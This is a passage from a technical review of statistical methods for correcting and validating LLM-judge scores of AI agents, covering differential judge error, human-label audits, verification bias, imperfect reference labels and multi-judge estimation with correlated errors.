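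The errors predicted from the task and outcome averaged 3.5 points in the gap between two versions. The remaining error, which depended on the agent, averaged 6.4 points, so the task and outcome weren't enough to predict how the judge would treat a particular agent. The total error was smaller because the two parts can offset each other.

Task difficulty also doesn't reliably predict how often a judge errs. On the web tasks, judges accepted about 12% of failures when no other agent had solved the task, and 23% to 26% when at least one had. On the coding tasks, the pattern was reversed, and judges were 38 to 48 percentage points less likely to accept a failed patch when every other agent had solved the issue than when none had. Correcting scores on one benchmark using the relationship between difficulty and error measured on the other could therefore make them less accurate.

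#### When some groups have too few labels

Adding more features makes the groups more likely to capture the cause, but leaves fewer labels in each group. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups, using four levels of length, four task families and three levels of tool use. If a group had fewer than five labeled successes or fewer than five labeled failures, they used the overall error rates for the correction.

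| Labeled validation runs | New agent's runs in usable groups | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80% | 7.7 points |

A random audit of 12% of the new agent's runs had an average error of about 2 points. The simulation shows that thousands of labels from other agents can be less useful than a random sample from the new agent. It doesn't establish how many labels the audit would save, because the paper doesn't give the new agent's total number of runs.

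If some groups have no usable labels, the evaluator can report a range instead of a single score. In one of the paper's examples, the usable groups contained 80% of the runs, and successes in those groups made up 44.5% of all runs. The other 20% could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the true success rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. It was 52.5%. Applying the error rates for short runs to the runs without usable labels gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below this range.

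### When a judge's ranking holds up

A judge with different error rates on two agents can still rank them correctly. The ranking reverses only if δ favors the worse agent and exceeds J times the true gap. Rankings are therefore most reliable when the true gap is large or when the judge favors the better agent.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared judge scores with success rates on τ²-bench for 25 agents, based on 14 models from six providers. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 7. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the rank correlation between agents' average scores and their success rates was 0.94, and it was 0.93 when a different model played the customers. In another test, the judge scores separated every working agent from four that the researchers had deliberately impaired, for example by cutting their replies short.

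But the ranking was much less reliable for similar agents. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. When the difference was smaller, this happened in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%. The 95% interval is wide, from 12% to 50%, because many of the agents share an underlying model.

This result doesn't isolate differential error, because shrinkage and random noise also make close pairs hard to rank. The success rates had standard errors of 3 to 6 points, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be chance errors in the reference order. Bodhwani and colleagues did find a sign of differential error. Claude Opus 4.8 favored agents based on Claude models by 0.75 points more than GPT-5.5 did on the seven-point scale.

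Their attempts to repair the ranking mostly failed:

- **Recalibration.** They adjusted the scores for the type of simulated customer, using human ratings. This raised the correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to make the adjustment, but it fell to 0.68 for customer types left out of that data.
- **More judges.** Averaging four judges left the error on close pairs at exactly 31%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.
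- **Abstention.** Declining to rank two agents when the gap in their scores was within sampling noise reduced the error to about 15%. The method ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

The coding and web results also show that judges can rank agents well overall. On SWE-bench, Li's judges ordered about 86% to 90% of agent pairs the same way as the tests, based on their rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. On the web tasks, the judges reversed the order in only four of 90 comparisons between agents. There, too, they were more likely to accept failures from the strongest agent than from the weakest, which helped preserve the order. The τ-bench reversal shows that evaluators can't assume judge errors will favor the stronger agent.

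### Auditing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents perform similarly, the evaluator can draw tasks at random and label both agents' runs on each task. The average difference between the labels is an unbiased estimate of the true gap. PPI++ can then use the judge's verdicts on the other tasks to make the estimate more precise, even if the judge errs differently on each agent.

The judge adds little to such a comparison. For Li's coding agents, an audit of 80 tasks gave these average 95% intervals:

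| Method | Total width of interval |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 14.9 points |
| PPI | 19.8 points |
| PPI++ | 14.2 points |

PPI++ narrowed the interval by only 5%, and by 13% for the web agents. Its intervals were slightly too narrow in very small audits, and Li suggests labeling at least 40 tasks.

The saving was small partly because the judges were weak, and partly because two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. Those tasks provide no evidence about which version is better. The judge helps only if it can tell the versions apart on the remaining tasks, which may be harder to judge. For the web agents, J was 0.55 on tasks that only one of the two agents solved, and 0.67 on the rest.

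For a judge without differential error, Li derived how the benefit for a comparison relates to the benefit for a single score:

benefit for a comparison = benefit for a single score × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)

Here r is the correlation between the two agents' outcomes across tasks, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two agents. The formula assumes that outcomes have the same variance for both agents, and that the judge's errors do too. In the running example, each label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.53 labels used alone, a benefit of 0.53. If r is 0.6 and the judge's errors are uncorrelated (rₑ = 0), the benefit falls to 0.53 × 0.4 = 0.21, so each label is worth about 1.2.

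Suppose two versions of an agent have different outcomes on 25% of tasks, and one is 5 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap on a 300-task benchmark, an evaluator would have to label both versions' runs on 217 tasks without a judge, or on 202 tasks with a judge as informative as the typical web judge. Showing that the better version would also do better on new tasks of the same kind would take 778 tasks without the judge and 613 with it. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks is too small for that, even if people label every run.

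## What the validation data must contain

Every correction described so far depends on runs people have labeled. A large validation sample can give a precise but wrong score if it leaves out the runs the judge rejected, or if its labels contain the same mistakes as the judge's verdicts.

### Dividing labels between failures and successes

Only failed runs can show how often a judge accepts failures. With 100 labeled failures, an evaluator can estimate an FPR of 0.30 to within about 9 points, and extra labels on successes don't help. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues propose dividing a fixed number of labels in three steps:

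1. Label a pilot sample of, for example, ten failed and ten successful runs.
2. Estimate the FPR and FNR from the pilot, after adding one imaginary right verdict and one wrong verdict to each group.
3. Choose the final numbers so that failures / successes = (1 / judged rate − 1) × √(FPR / FNR).

With the running example's exact rates, the ratio is 0.85 × √3 = 1.48, which gives the earlier split of 119 failures out of 200 labels. A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of that split. If the judge accepts three of the ten failures and rejects one of the ten successes, the rule gives 109 failures and 91 successes. If it rejects none of the successes, which happens about a third of the time, the rule gives 126 and 74.

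The rule is also an approximation for judges with low error rates. Minimizing the variance directly would put 139 labels on failures, but the standard error would still be about 6 points.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows which runs failed until someone labels them. Finding 139 failures from an agent that fails 60% of the time would require labeling about 232 random runs, including 93 successes. A random sample of 200 already contains about 120 failures and 80 successes, almost exactly the split the rule recommends. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, finding 100 failures takes about 1,000 labels.

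Collecting failures only where they are easy to find changes the measured FPR. In the running example, 91% of rejected runs are failures, but the judge caught all of these failures. Crashed runs are also easy to collect, but they are easy to judge, so an FPR measured on them would be too low for runs that end with a plausible but wrong result. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns of this problem in medicine, where studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to select clear-cut cases.

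Leaving out ambiguous runs can have a similar effect. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for agents that operate computers, discarded 109 runs, about 10% of those annotated, because of remaining quality problems. That is reasonable when building a benchmark for judges, but an audit of an agent's score has to keep every run that counts toward the score, even those that experts find hard to label.

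An evaluator can safely use the judge's verdicts to choose which runs to audit if the audit probabilities are known. But learning the best probabilities from a pilot takes a lot of data. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, a uniform random audit had a variance 7.7% above the best possible. A pilot reduced that excess to 7.6% with 20,000 runs and to 1.8% with 500,000. For a benchmark of a few hundred runs, a uniform audit is simpler and almost as good.

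*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) reports larger gains from choosing which items people label, with up to 41% better precision than random sampling. That result is for estimating how well a judge agrees with people, not an agent's success rate.

### When people check only the accepted runs

A team that is short of time might check only the runs that the judge accepted, to remove false successes from the score. In the running example, people would check 270 runs and find that 180 succeeded. They would know nothing about the other 230, which could all have failed or all have succeeded:

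- lowest possible success rate: 180 / 500 = 0.36
- highest possible success rate: (180 + 230) / 500 = 0.82

Checking a random fifth of the rejected runs narrows this range considerably. A typical sample of 46 contains 4 successes, which implies about 4 × 230 / 46 = 20 successes among all the rejected runs. The estimated success rate is then (180 + 20) / 500 = 0.40, with a 95% interval from about 37% to 46%.

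The scaling step also matters for the judge's error rates. If the evaluator calculates them from the checked runs alone, accepted runs are heavily overrepresented:

| Measure | Checked runs only | Rejected runs scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 180/184 = 0.98 | 180/200 = 0.90 |
| FPR | 90/132 = 0.68 | 90/300 = 0.30 |
| J | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate | −48% | 40% |

Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It arises because doctors usually order a biopsy or other definitive test only after a positive screening result. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the scaling correction in 1983, but according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a later review still found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

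Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which verification bias makes a weak screening test look sensitive. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. The scan's sensitivity is 91% among patients who had a biopsy but 57% after correction for the bias.

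The corrected sensitivity is very unstable, because each cancer found after a normal scan stands for ten in the full group. If doctors had found one such cancer instead of five, the estimate would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study in which a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

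The estimate of an agent's success rate is less sensitive to the number of successes found in the checks than the estimate of the judge's TPR. If the 46 checks in the running example had found two or six successes instead of four, the estimated TPR would be 95% or 86%, but the estimated success rate would only change to 38% or 42%.

Begg and Greenes' method assumes that the decision to check a run depends only on the verdict. That assumption fails if reviewers pick rejected runs that look borderline or that users complained about. If 10 of 46 such runs had succeeded, the method would put the success rate at 46%. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) recommend recording whatever might influence which patients get the definitive test, so that a statistical model can adjust for it. The model can't adjust for reasons that nobody recorded.

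Using different reference standards for accepted and rejected runs causes another bias. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick test for elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most of those with a negative result had only a follow-up phone call. Some patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway, and a correction based on them put the reliability of negative results below the 97% that doctors wanted. Similarly, if experts read the accepted runs but a script checks the rejected ones, the two sets of labels may reflect different definitions of success. The evaluator should report the two sets separately or use the same method for both.

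### When the reference labels are wrong

Suppose an agent succeeds on 400 of 1,000 runs, and a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. The experts who check the judge are right 95% of the time on both successes and failures. They therefore label 590 runs as failed, of which 570 are real failures and 20 are successes. If their errors are independent of the judge's, the judge accepts 57 of the real failures and 18 of the mislabeled successes. Its FPR appears to be 75 / 590, or 12.7%, instead of 10%.

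The judge can also look better than it is. If all of the experts' mistakes are on runs that the judge also gets wrong, the labels hide those errors:

| Reference labels | Apparent TPR | Apparent FPR | Apparent J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 95% right, independent errors | 0.84 | 0.127 | 0.71 |
| 95% right, shared errors | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With either set of imperfect labels, the corrected success rate is 41% because the experts labeled 41% of the runs as successes. More labels of the same quality would not bring it closer to 40%.

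Independent label errors distort a judge's measured FPR more when the agent is strong. If the agent succeeded on 900 of the 1,000 runs, the experts would label 140 as failed, but 45 of those would actually be successes. The judge would accept about 50 of the 140, so its FPR would appear to be 36%. Label errors could therefore make a judge seem more lenient toward strong agents even if it treats all agents alike. So the evidence for the pattern Li found among coding agents depends partly on the check that test errors didn't rise with capability.

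If the experts' own error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them too. In the first example, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.41 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.40. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three similar methods for correcting a test's sensitivity and specificity, all of which require independent errors.

The assumption that the judge's errors are independent of the experts' errors is hard to defend when both use the same evidence. A false statement in an agent's final message could mislead both, as could a screenshot that doesn't show a changed setting. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test with 80% sensitivity appears to have 96% sensitivity when its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with those of a reference test that misses half of all cases.

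Errors that a judge shares with the reference labels are a particular danger when choosing between judges. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference between two tests only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. An evaluator who uses a language model to help write the reference labels should therefore be careful when comparing that model with other judges.

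#### How accurate are expert labels?

Agreement between experts gives a rough idea of their accuracy. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's WebArena runs, and the two annotators agreed on 89.3% of them. If both accepted the same share of runs, Cohen's kappa is about 0.78. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each was right about 94% of the time, close to the 95% in the example.

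Other studies found similar or lower agreement. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of phone runs in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* and on 83.3% of computer-use runs in *OSReward*. All three *OSReward* annotators agreed on only 75% of runs. Both projects reviewed disagreements before settling on a label, which should make the final labels more accurate than one annotator's. But when *OSReward* re-examined 373 runs as candidates for a harder subset, it found that 18 were mislabeled.

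Measuring agreement between experts can't detect mistakes they share. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench had labeled as successes and considered 8 of them (27%) failures. In one, the task was to find a product whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a screenshot from a phone. If each label had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, only about 14% of the success labels would be wrong. The sample is small (the 95% interval is 12% to 46%), and the expert could also be mistaken.

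*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* recommends having several experts read each case and using their agreement (kappa) to correct the measured sensitivity and specificity. This helps when experts are inconsistent. The evaluator needs different evidence, such as the final state of the database, to find mistakes that all the experts make.

#### Faults in SWE-bench tests

Tests can also accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for SWE-bench Verified tests that were too weak by writing plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a similar search overturned the verdict on 26.8% of passing patches.

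Some of the overturned patches may be correct, because a new test can require something that the issue didn't specify. *SWE-ABS* found this problem in its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, and fixed or removed those tests before reporting results. *SWE-Proof* counted a new test if the agent's patch failed it and the maintainers' fix passed it, so the agent's patch could still be a valid alternative to that fix.

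The original tests can be too strict as well. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a date-selection tool that crashed when given a very large year. The issue asked only for the crash to stop, but the test required the tool to return the exact text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for such requirements, and both flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

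One of the two models, Claude Opus 5.5, then loosened the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. This would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, which fail about 127 of the 500 tasks on average. If all these patches are correct, a perfect judge would appear to have an FPR of roughly 25% to 50% on these agents. This range is probably too high, because loosening tests can also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

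Tests will look too lenient to an evaluator who checks only passing patches and too strict to one who checks only failing patches. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to robot software, measures both kinds of error and publishes both rates or neither. Evaluators who use test results as reference labels should do the same, with experts reviewing random samples of passing and failing runs.

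### Task types, run lengths and related tasks

A random audit represents every kind of run on average, but a small audit can miss the rare ones. If 2% of runs involve refunds, a random sample of 100 labels has a 13% chance of including none of them. The overall score is still unbiased, but the audit can't support a claim about refunds. To support one, the evaluator needs to audit refund runs at a higher rate and give each one less weight in the overall score.

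A transported correction also needs labeled successes and labeled failures for each type of run. Successes may be scarce among long runs. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 707 of the AgentRewardBench runs exceeded its step budget, and annotators labeled 94% of those as failures. That leaves only about 42 successes for measuring a judge's sensitivity on such runs.

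Evaluators also need to consider whether runs are independent. If an agent attempts each of 100 tasks five times, the 500 results contain less information than results from 500 different tasks. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation between runs of the same task

If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 500 runs give about as much information as 167 independent ones. For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the 95% interval around a judged rate of 54% widens from ±4.4 points to ±7.6. Labels are also correlated within tasks, so it is better to label one random run from each of 100 tasks than all five runs from 20 tasks.

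Different tasks can also be related, for example if they come from the same code repository. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. When the analysis treated the tasks as independent, it found at least one false difference between agents in 19% of simulations. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

### Checking the results before the audit is finished

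Ordinary intervals lose their guarantee if the evaluator stops labeling once the answer seems clear, because each check is another chance for a misleading result. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the trials.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each look at the data, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler betting against each possible success rate. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is below 60%. Each failed run multiplies the money by 1.3, and each success multiplies it by 0.8.

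If the true rate is 60%, the bet is fair, because 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is 40%, the money typically grows by about 7% per label and passes $20 after about 44 labels. The evaluator can then rule out 60%. The confidence sequence contains every rate the evaluator hasn't yet ruled out.

Ameur and colleagues' version combines bets in both directions and also uses the judge's verdicts. In their simulation, its intervals contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of trials, but by the end they were wider on average than ordinary intervals. The guarantee requires an unchanged agent and independently drawn tasks, so it doesn't cover related tasks or sampling without replacement from a small benchmark. Many agent evaluations involve one or both.

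A simpler option is to plan a few looks at the data in advance and use a wider interval at each. With three looks, using 98.3% intervals keeps the overall chance of an error at or below 5%, and each interval is about 22% wider than a 95% interval.

### When to label again

If the judge or its prompt changes, the old labels remain correct because the runs are the same. The evaluator can apply the new judge to those runs and measure its error rates without new human labels. Changing the prompt can affect these rates. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced their detailed instructions with one paragraph, the share of overly strict tasks that GPT-6.1 Sol caught fell from 88% to 77%, while the share for Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed.

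Some verdicts change when the same judge is rerun on the same input, so the evaluator should also rerun the old judge for comparison. When Aggarwal and Hu repeated the same prompt, the two judges' combined decision changed on 6 of 138 tasks. Rescoring the labeled runs regularly is also worthwhile if a company hosts the judge model and might update it without notice.

The judge's error rates may change with a new agent, as the coding results showed. Li points out that rescoring a fixed set of labeled runs shows whether the judge is stable, but not whether it is accurate on a new agent's work. The evaluator therefore needs to audit a new random sample of runs after any change to the model, tools or instructions that might affect how the agent works. The old labels can still help choose the weight that PPI++ gives to the judge, since the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance.

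A team also needs new labels when it adds tasks or changes its definition of success. If it decides that breaking a company policy now counts as failure, it has to review the old labels as well.

### Labels needed for each claim

| Claim | Labels needed | What to report if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds X% of the time | A random audit of its own runs, including rejected ones | The judged rate, described as such; if people checked only accepted runs, the lowest and highest possible rates |
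| The judge accepts X% of failed runs | Labeled failures from both accepted and rejected runs, weighted by audit probability | The share of accepted runs that succeeded, if people checked those |
| The new agent is better than the old one | Labels for both agents on the same randomly chosen tasks | The raw gap, with a warning that the judge may treat the agents differently |
| Old error rates still apply to a new agent | Enough labels from the new agent to compare both TPR and FPR | Raw and corrected scores for a range of plausible error rates |
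| The agent succeeds X% of the time on a certain type of task | A random audit within that type | The overall score only |
| A pass on the tests means the work is correct | Expert review of random passing and failing runs | The pass rate on the tests |
| The agent would do as well on new tasks of the same kind | Labels spread over many tasks, with an interval that allows for related ones | A score for these tasks only |
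| The result was clear enough to stop labeling early | Randomly ordered labels, with a confidence sequence or a planned number of looks | The number of looks and the reason for stopping, with a warning that the interval may be too narrow |

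## Estimating judge error from several judges without trusted labels

If several judges read the same runs, an evaluator can use the pattern of their agreement to estimate the agent's true success rate and each judge's error rates without human labels. These estimates depend on strong assumptions.

The method of estimating error rates without trusted labels comes from medicine, where there is often no perfect test to check the others against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) applied it to patient records containing observers' mistakes. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) applied it to two tests given to the same people in each of two populations.

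### Counting unknowns and verdict patterns

Two judges can give four pairs of verdicts on a run: both accept, both reject, only the first accepts, or only the second accepts. An evaluator can measure how often each pair occurs, but the four shares must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. The five unknowns are the agent's success rate and each judge's TPR and FPR, so many combinations of values would fit the data.

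Adding a second agent or a third judge provides enough numbers:

| Design | Unknowns | Independent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one agent | 5 | 3 |
| Two judges, two agents | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one agent | 7 | 7 |
| Six judges, one agent | 13 | 63 |

The two-agent design is Hui and Walter's method with agents in place of populations. According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, the method requires that the populations differ in prevalence, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests' errors are independent given the true status.

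The second requirement is a problem because judges' error rates often differ between agents. Suppose two agents succeed on 40% and 60% of runs. One judge accepts 90% of successful runs and the other accepts 80%, and both accept 30% of failed runs. The method recovers the two success rates exactly. But if both judges accept 40% of the stronger agent's failed runs, the method estimates the success rates as 51% and 79%. Li found larger differences in judge error than this between strong and weak coding agents.

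### Solving for three judges

Using three judges on one agent avoids this requirement. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time and the judges have these error rates, which the evaluator doesn't know:

| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | Runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 54% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |

Judges A and B both accept 34.2% of runs. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.54 × 0.50 = 27%. The difference, 0.072, is their covariance. It is positive because both judges are more likely to accept successful runs. Ameur and colleagues show that, if the judges' errors are independent once the truth is known:

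covariance of A and B = v × J of A × J of B

Here v is the true rate × (1 − true rate). The covariance is also 0.072 for A and C, and it is 0.060 for B and C. The three covariances give three equations with four unknowns, v and the three J values.

The fourth equation uses all three judges at once. For each run, the evaluator codes each verdict as 1 or 0, subtracts that judge's acceptance rate and multiplies the three results. The average over all runs is T:

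T = v × (1 − 2 × true rate) × J of A × J of B × J of C

In the example, T is 0.0072. The evaluator can now solve for everything:

1. Divide T² by the product of the three covariances. The J values cancel, leaving (1 − 4v) / v. This equals 1/6, so v = 0.24.
2. Find the success rate. A v of 0.24 means either 40% or 60%. T is positive, so the rate is below half, or 40%.
3. Find each J. For A, J² = 0.072 × 0.072 / (0.24 × 0.060) = 0.36, so J = 0.60.
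4. Find the error rates. A's FPR is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.30, and its TPR is 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90.

The second step assumes that all three judges are better than chance. The judges would give the same verdicts to an agent that succeeded 60% of the time if every judge accepted failures more often than successes. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* describes the same ambiguity for medical tests.

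The method also needs many runs, because T is small and hard to measure. With 500 runs, the standard error of T is about 0.005, which is too large to tell reliably whether the success rate is above or below half. The 95% interval for the success rate is roughly ±13 points, about as wide as the Rogan–Gladen interval with 200 validation labels. With 10,000 runs, it is about ±3 points.

Dawid and Skene's approach also works with more judges. It typically starts by treating the majority verdict on each run as correct and estimating each judge's error rates from that. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each run succeeded, re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change. In the example, a run accepted by all three judges has a 95% chance of having succeeded. If only A and B accept a run, the chance is 67%.

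### What happens when judges share mistakes

*Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification*, a genetics paper, calls the independence assumption "uncheckable but usually justifiable". The assumption is harder to justify for language model judges that read the same transcript and may have learned from similar data.

Suppose the agent in the example really succeeds only 30% of the time. Another 10% of its runs are convincing failures, which each judge accepts as often as it accepts real successes. The remaining 60% are obvious failures, which the judges accept at the rates in the table. Every pattern of verdicts is as common as before, so the equations again give a success rate of 40% and an FPR of 0.30 for A, although A's true FPR is now 0.39.

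The method has correctly estimated how many runs look successful to the judges, but not how many succeeded. Adding more runs, or more judges that mistake the same failures for successes, wouldn't reveal the error.

The results can also be wrong when only two judges share mistakes. Suppose the true success rate is 40% and all the error rates are as in the table, but A and B jointly accept 20% of failures instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent. C's errors remain independent of theirs.

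| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 56% |
| J of A | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| J of B | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| J of C | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Judges A and B seem more accurate because they agree with each other, and C seems less accurate because it disagrees with them. An evaluator who dropped the judge with the lowest estimated J would remove the only judge whose errors are independent.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

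*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would provide as much information:

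effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, against a predicted rate of about 0.02%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

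Some of this overlap may reflect ambiguous questions, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The figure was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two similar datasets and on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

Dawid and Skene's method labeled 70.7% of items correctly on the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On one of the other datasets, it did slightly better than the majority vote, with 89.5% against 88.7%.

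*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two answers. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so their ten votes gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together they had 1.4 effective votes, a measure of how much of their information was independent. Adding small models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But a panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3%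 for the three frontier judges alone.

Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In one experiment, ten judges voted on repeated samples of 100 pairs. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once. On math questions, the two ways of counting disagreed in no more than 2% of samples. Combining the votes on each pair before running the test avoids this mistake.

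A low correlation between judges' votes doesn't prove that a panel is reliable. Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the reference labels to simulate a group of judges failing together. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet the accuracy of decisions supported by at least 75% of the judges fell to 79%.

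Neither study tested judges on agent runs. For web agents, Ameur and colleagues report an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench. Among runs with the same outcome and similar length, dependence ranged from 0.41 to 0.70 for pairs of judges, including two that used the same underlying model. In their own simulation, stronger dependence raised the average error of the three-judge estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 points. Auditing a random 10% of the runs kept the error at or below 1 point.

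### Models that allow for shared errors

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace the independence assumption with a model from the physics of magnets. The Ising model gives each judge a score for accepting and each pair of judges a further score for accepting together:

P(verdicts | truth) ∝ exp(sum of scores for judges that accept + sum of scores for pairs that both accept)

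A positive pair score means two judges tend to accept the same runs, and a negative one means they rarely do. In the simpler version, the pair scores are the same for successes and failures. The best decision is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for judges that repeat each other. In the fuller version, the pair scores differ between successes and failures, so agreement between two particular judges can itself be evidence for or against success.

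In one example, judges 1 and 3 usually agree and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. A method that assumes independence gives a 97% probability that the answer is yes, even when given each judge's exact error rates. The Ising model gives 4%, because this combination of votes almost never occurs when the answer is yes.

The models also did better on real data. Six judges assessed whether passages answered questions, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were accurate:

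| Task | Fuller Ising model | Simpler Ising model | Weighted vote assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 79% | 77% | 72% |
| Summaries | 68% | 64% | 61% |

This is a useful counterexample to Kohli's conclusion that better ways of combining votes can't help much. Kohli did not test an Ising model. But the table shows how often each method labeled an item correctly, not how close it came to the true success rate. The main results also don't compare the Ising models with the best single judge, which beat Kohli's panel on two of the three sentence datasets.

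The extra scores add unknowns. With three judges, the simpler version has 10 unknowns and the fuller one has 13, but the judges' verdicts still provide only 7 independent numbers. The simpler version needs at least four judges and the fuller one at least five. Even with that many judges, the unknowns may not have a unique solution.

An Ising model also cannot detect the convincing failures described above. The independence model already fits those verdicts perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer a more complicated explanation with a lower success rate. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using small labeled samples to decide how much dependence between judges to include in the model.

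Ameur and colleagues instead let the covariances and T differ from their values under the independence equations by up to a stated amount. In one simulation, the true success rate was 52.5% and the independence equations gave 50.2%. Allowing for the full dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41% to 60%. An evaluator needs human labels or other outside evidence to decide how much dependence to allow, because it can't be estimated from the same three judges' verdicts.

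### Reporting a range of success rates

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if judges' errors may be related in any way, their verdicts are consistent with every success rate from 0% to 100% without further assumptions. The judges might give the same mix of verdicts on successes as on failures, and adding more judges doesn't rule this out.

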